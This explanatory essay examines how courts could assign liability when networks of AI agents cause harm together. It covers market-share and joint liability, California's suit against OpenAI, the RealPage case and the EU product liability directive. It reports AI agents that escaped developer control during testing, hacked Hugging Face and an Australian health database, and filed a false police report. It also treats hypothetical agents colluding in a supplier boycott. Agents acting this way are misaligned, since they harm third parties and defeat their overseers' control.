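
Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the entire loss from any liable owner, and that owner must then recover the others' shares. If 40 of the 100 owners are bankrupt or untraceable, the other 60 end up paying about $16,700 each. This helps the supplier, which needs to find only one solvent owner.

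Market-share liability divides the loss without proof of who caused which part. The Supreme Court of California adopted it in 1980 for DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it in pregnancy. The daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so each liable manufacturer paid according to its share of sales. Under this rule, the supplier would get $10,000 from each owner, but it might have to pursue all 100, and many lawsuits cost more than $10,000.

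The table shows what happens if one owner switches off its agent after four days while the other 99 continue. The total loss falls to $994,000, and that owner gives up $1,800 in savings. Every row except the first assumes that a court has held all the owners liable.

| Rule | Owes after ten days | Owes after four days | Does halting early pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, with no carelessness found | Nothing | Nothing | No |
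| Joint and several | Up to $1,000,000, less what it recovers from others | Up to $994,000, less what it recovers from others | Only if leaving reduces its final share |
| Share of normal cardboard purchases | $10,000 | $9,940 | No, it saves only $60 |
| Share of requests sent | $10,000 | $4,000 | Yes, it saves $6,000 |

How a court measures each owner's share therefore matters as much as the liability rule. Joint liability gives owners a strong reason to stay out of a harmful network but may give them little reason to leave once they have joined. A court could give them that reason by holding an owner liable only for the loss up to the day it halts its agent ($400,000 in this example).

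*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) proposes joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a harm that nobody can divide. In its experiments, mock jurors shifted some blame from the AI system to its user, which could leave a victim with a claim against someone unable to pay. Nevada and Oregon generally limit careless defendants to their own shares, but already make a similar exception by keeping joint liability for some environmental harms. The proposal would not help this supplier, because it still requires each defendant to have been careless.

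*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that a court look for carelessness in the exchanges between an owner and its agent, and ask when the agent departed from the task its owner had authorised. This test suits cases where an owner watched its agent drift and approved each step. It is less useful for the website overload, where checking prices was always part of the task and only the number of agents made it harmful.

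### California's suit against OpenAI

Blame is much easier to assign when one company runs all the agents. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by assuring the public that it tested models in secure, monitored environments while knowingly leaving out safeguards. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning interference with a right that a community shares, on the grounds that further tests could endanger any computer connected to the internet.

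Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", since OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed. The 27 June alert supports this, because OpenAI's staff traced the activity to the hacking test and let it continue. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

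The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations and return any money it obtained improperly. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But a court might count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting its deceptive communications about surgical mesh individually.

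OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other laboratories share a known problem is a weak excuse for letting it continue, though it may help OpenAI argue about which precautions were reasonable. In early December the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had ruled on the claims.

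A private suit came first. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September under the same competition law, alleging that the company had also broken California's anti-hacking law. The suit alleges that employees or officers caused the access knowingly or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants an injunction but no damages. It says it is entitled to sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

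LASST relies on a California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that others were at fault. OpenAI has few others to blame for its own agents, but in the website example each of the 100 owners could blame the other 99.

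A November suit by four advocacy groups names five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. But each attack listed at the start of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) involves one company's agents. The attacks include an intrusion into an Australian health database by an OpenAI agent and a false report to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model.

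In a nuisance case in 2017, a California appeals court held three companies jointly liable for the cost of removing lead paint from older houses, without proof of whose paint was in which house. The companies, which settled for $305 million in 2019, had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The owners of the purchasing agents had no comparable knowledge, at least until someone told them about the overload.

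### RealPage and what counts as an agreement

A firm is normally free to stop buying cardboard, so the supplier's best claim in the earlier boycott example would be that the firms agreed to withhold their orders. If that claim succeeded, US competition law would make each participant liable for three times the whole loss, with no right to recover any of it from the others. A firm responsible for 1% of a $1 million loss could owe $3 million.

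The litigation over RealPage, a Texas software company, shows how courts may find an agreement among firms that never spoke to one another. Landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and vacancies, and its software used the data to recommend rents to them and their competitors. Renters began suing in 2022, and the US Justice Department sued in August 2024 and later added several large landlords as defendants.

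In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee allowed the main renters' case to proceed. The judge considered the data sharing the most persuasive evidence of an agreement, because each landlord had supplied its data knowing that rivals would do the same and that RealPage would use everything to set recommendations. The landlords didn't need to have exchanged promises directly. However, the judge decided only that the allegations were plausible. The judge also declined to treat the arrangement as automatically illegal, so the renters would have had to prove that it harmed competition.

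Most of the main defendants settled before any trial tested those allegations. In October 2025 a court filing showed that Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, and 25 other companies had agreed to pay renters more than $141 million. The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage the following month. RealPage would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing, but its software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent. The company could train its models only on private data at least a year old.

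The pooled data seems to have been essential. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with another.

The purchasing agents have no shared vendor, so there is no contract through which every firm supplied its data. An email proposing that everyone withhold orders might be more direct evidence of an agreement than a software subscription. But a court would have to decide whether an agent's reply commits an owner who never read it, and US courts have not settled that. If the agents only watched public prices and each independently decided to wait, there would be no agreement.

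The Justice Department could change the pricing of many landlords by having one company rewrite its software. The purchasing agents have no such vendor, so the department would need orders against thousands of owners, or the cooperation of their model providers, to change the agents' behaviour.

Competition law rewards an owner for leaving early. A firm that clearly withdraws from a conspiracy, for example by telling the other members, can avoid liability for what they do later. The first to confess and cooperate under the Justice Department's leniency programme may also owe victims only the actual loss from its own dealings, in this case $10,000 instead of up to $3 million. But an owner can use the programme only if it knows about the boycott.

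### What changes in the European Union on 9 December

The EU's revised product liability directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective AI agent can therefore claim against its developer without proving that the developer was careless.

Several provisions suit AI agents. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A developer remains responsible for defects in updates it controls, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, once the victim shows that this is likely.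 Developers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and none can reduce what it owes the victim because a third party's actions also contributed to the damage.

The cardboard supplier could not claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not lost sales or damage to property or data used only for business. If interacting energy agents switched off a family's heating and the pipes burst, the family might have a claim.

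Even the family would have to show that at least one agent was defective. If each agent worked as designed and the damage came from their combined actions, a court could decide that a safe agent should have anticipated the others, or that every agent met the standard and nobody is liable. The directive doesn't settle this. Its rule holding developers jointly liable applies only after the court has found more than one of them liable.

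The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an open-source model into a commercial product can still be liable for that product, but an individual who downloads a model and runs it privately is usually not liable under the directive. Claims against careless users fall under each country's law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

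### Owners, developers, platforms or insurers

One advantage of making owners liable is that each can stop its own agent completely. Owner liability also follows the ordinary law of agency, under which a person who appoints an agent generally answers for what the agent does within its authority. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* applies that law to AI agents, but warns that the law's usual tools, such as monitoring and incentives, may fail when agents act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. An owner may see nothing wrong in its own agent's records while the network is doing serious damage.

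Model developers can change the behaviour of many agents at once and can usually afford to pay damages. Liability would give them a reason to test how their models behave in groups. But when agents built on half a dozen models cause harm together, it is difficult to tell which model was at fault. Developers of open-weight models would also have to pay for harm caused by copies they can neither monitor nor stop.

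Holding a platform operator liable makes sense where the operator can see the agents' interactions and close the site, as on Moltbook. The purchasing agents use email, so there is no platform operator to sue. Moltbook's terms instead make users responsible for their agents. Such a contract can divide losses among the people who accept it, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that it may not help a stranger whom the agents harm, who has to rely on general rules such as negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, has left open how those rules interact with prior contracts when several AI agents are involved.

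Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a collective of agents somewhat like a company, which answers as one legal entity for what its employees do together. Victims would then not have to work out each agent's part in the harm. But unlike a company, a leaderless network has no name or directors, and it has no shared funds unless the law requires its members to contribute money in advance.

Compulsory insurance would spread losses among the agents' owners. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability and mandatory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with joint liability where a system had several operators, but the proposal never became law. Insurance would work best alongside a fund for harm by agents nobody can trace, like the funds that compensate people hit by unidentified drivers. If 10,000 owners each ran one purchasing agent, and the agents together caused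 one $1 million loss a year, insurance would cost each owner about $100 a year, before administration.

The actual price could be much higher. Insurers rely on most customers not having losses at the same time, but agents that share models or copy one another may fail together. Since January 2026, standard US policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general business cover, so a legal duty to insure might be hard to meet.

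No single rule is likely to suit every network. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The website overload is miscoordination. Charging each owner for the requests its agent sent would compensate the supplier and reward owners who halted their agents early. The boycott is closer to collusion, and joint liability is fairer there if the owners knew about it and let it continue. IDs would make both rules easier to apply, and insurance could pay for the owners who can't be found.

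### Paying for a wrongful halt

Liability can also deter someone from halting agents. Perez writes that talk of a "kill switch" conceals questions, including who is responsible for a stop that is wrongful, fails or comes too late.

A halt can go wrong, as one by Microsoft did in 2014. A month after the GameOver Zeus takedown, Microsoft persuaded a US court to give it control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to control malware. Microsoft meant to block only the harmful traffic, but its system also disrupted legitimate users. No-IP said about 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled with No-IP.

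US courts generally require a private party that obtains a preliminary injunction to post security, which can compensate the defendant if the order proves wrongful, but the federal government is exempt. Stock exchanges also have strong protection from lawsuits. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that Nasdaq was immune from a suit over its handling of cancelled trades because it had been acting as a regulator. A model provider or cloud host has no comparable status. Its contracts may let it suspend customers and limit what it owes them, but those terms don't necessarily bind the customers' own clients.

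Suppose a provider could stop all 100 agents in the website example before they did any damage. If they are harmful, it prevents a loss of $1 million. If they are harmless, it costs their owners $250,000 in missed orders. Let q be the probability that the agents are harmful. Ignoring the cost of a justified halt, stopping them is worthwhile overall when

q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $250,000,

which means when q is above 20%. But suppose the provider would owe the full $250,000 for a mistaken halt and only 1% of the loss, $10,000, for failing to act. It would then wait until q exceeded 250,000/260,000, or about 96%. If it owed nothing for failing to act, it would have no financial reason to halt the agents at all.

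Complete immunity would remove a provider's fear of being sued, but also let it cut off customers carelessly or to favour its own products. US law already gives online services some protection when they block objectionable material in good faith. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that this protection did not cover a security company accused of blocking a competitor's software for commercial advantage.

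A better arrangement would protect brief halts that a provider makes in good faith and for recorded reasons, and pay most of the innocent owners' losses from the insurance fund. If the fund paid 90%, the provider's cost for a mistaken halt would fall to $25,000, and it would halt agents once the probability that they were harmful reached about 71%. To bring that threshold back to 20%, the fund would have to pay 99%, so that the provider bore 1% of the loss whether it halted harmless agents or failed to halt harmful ones.
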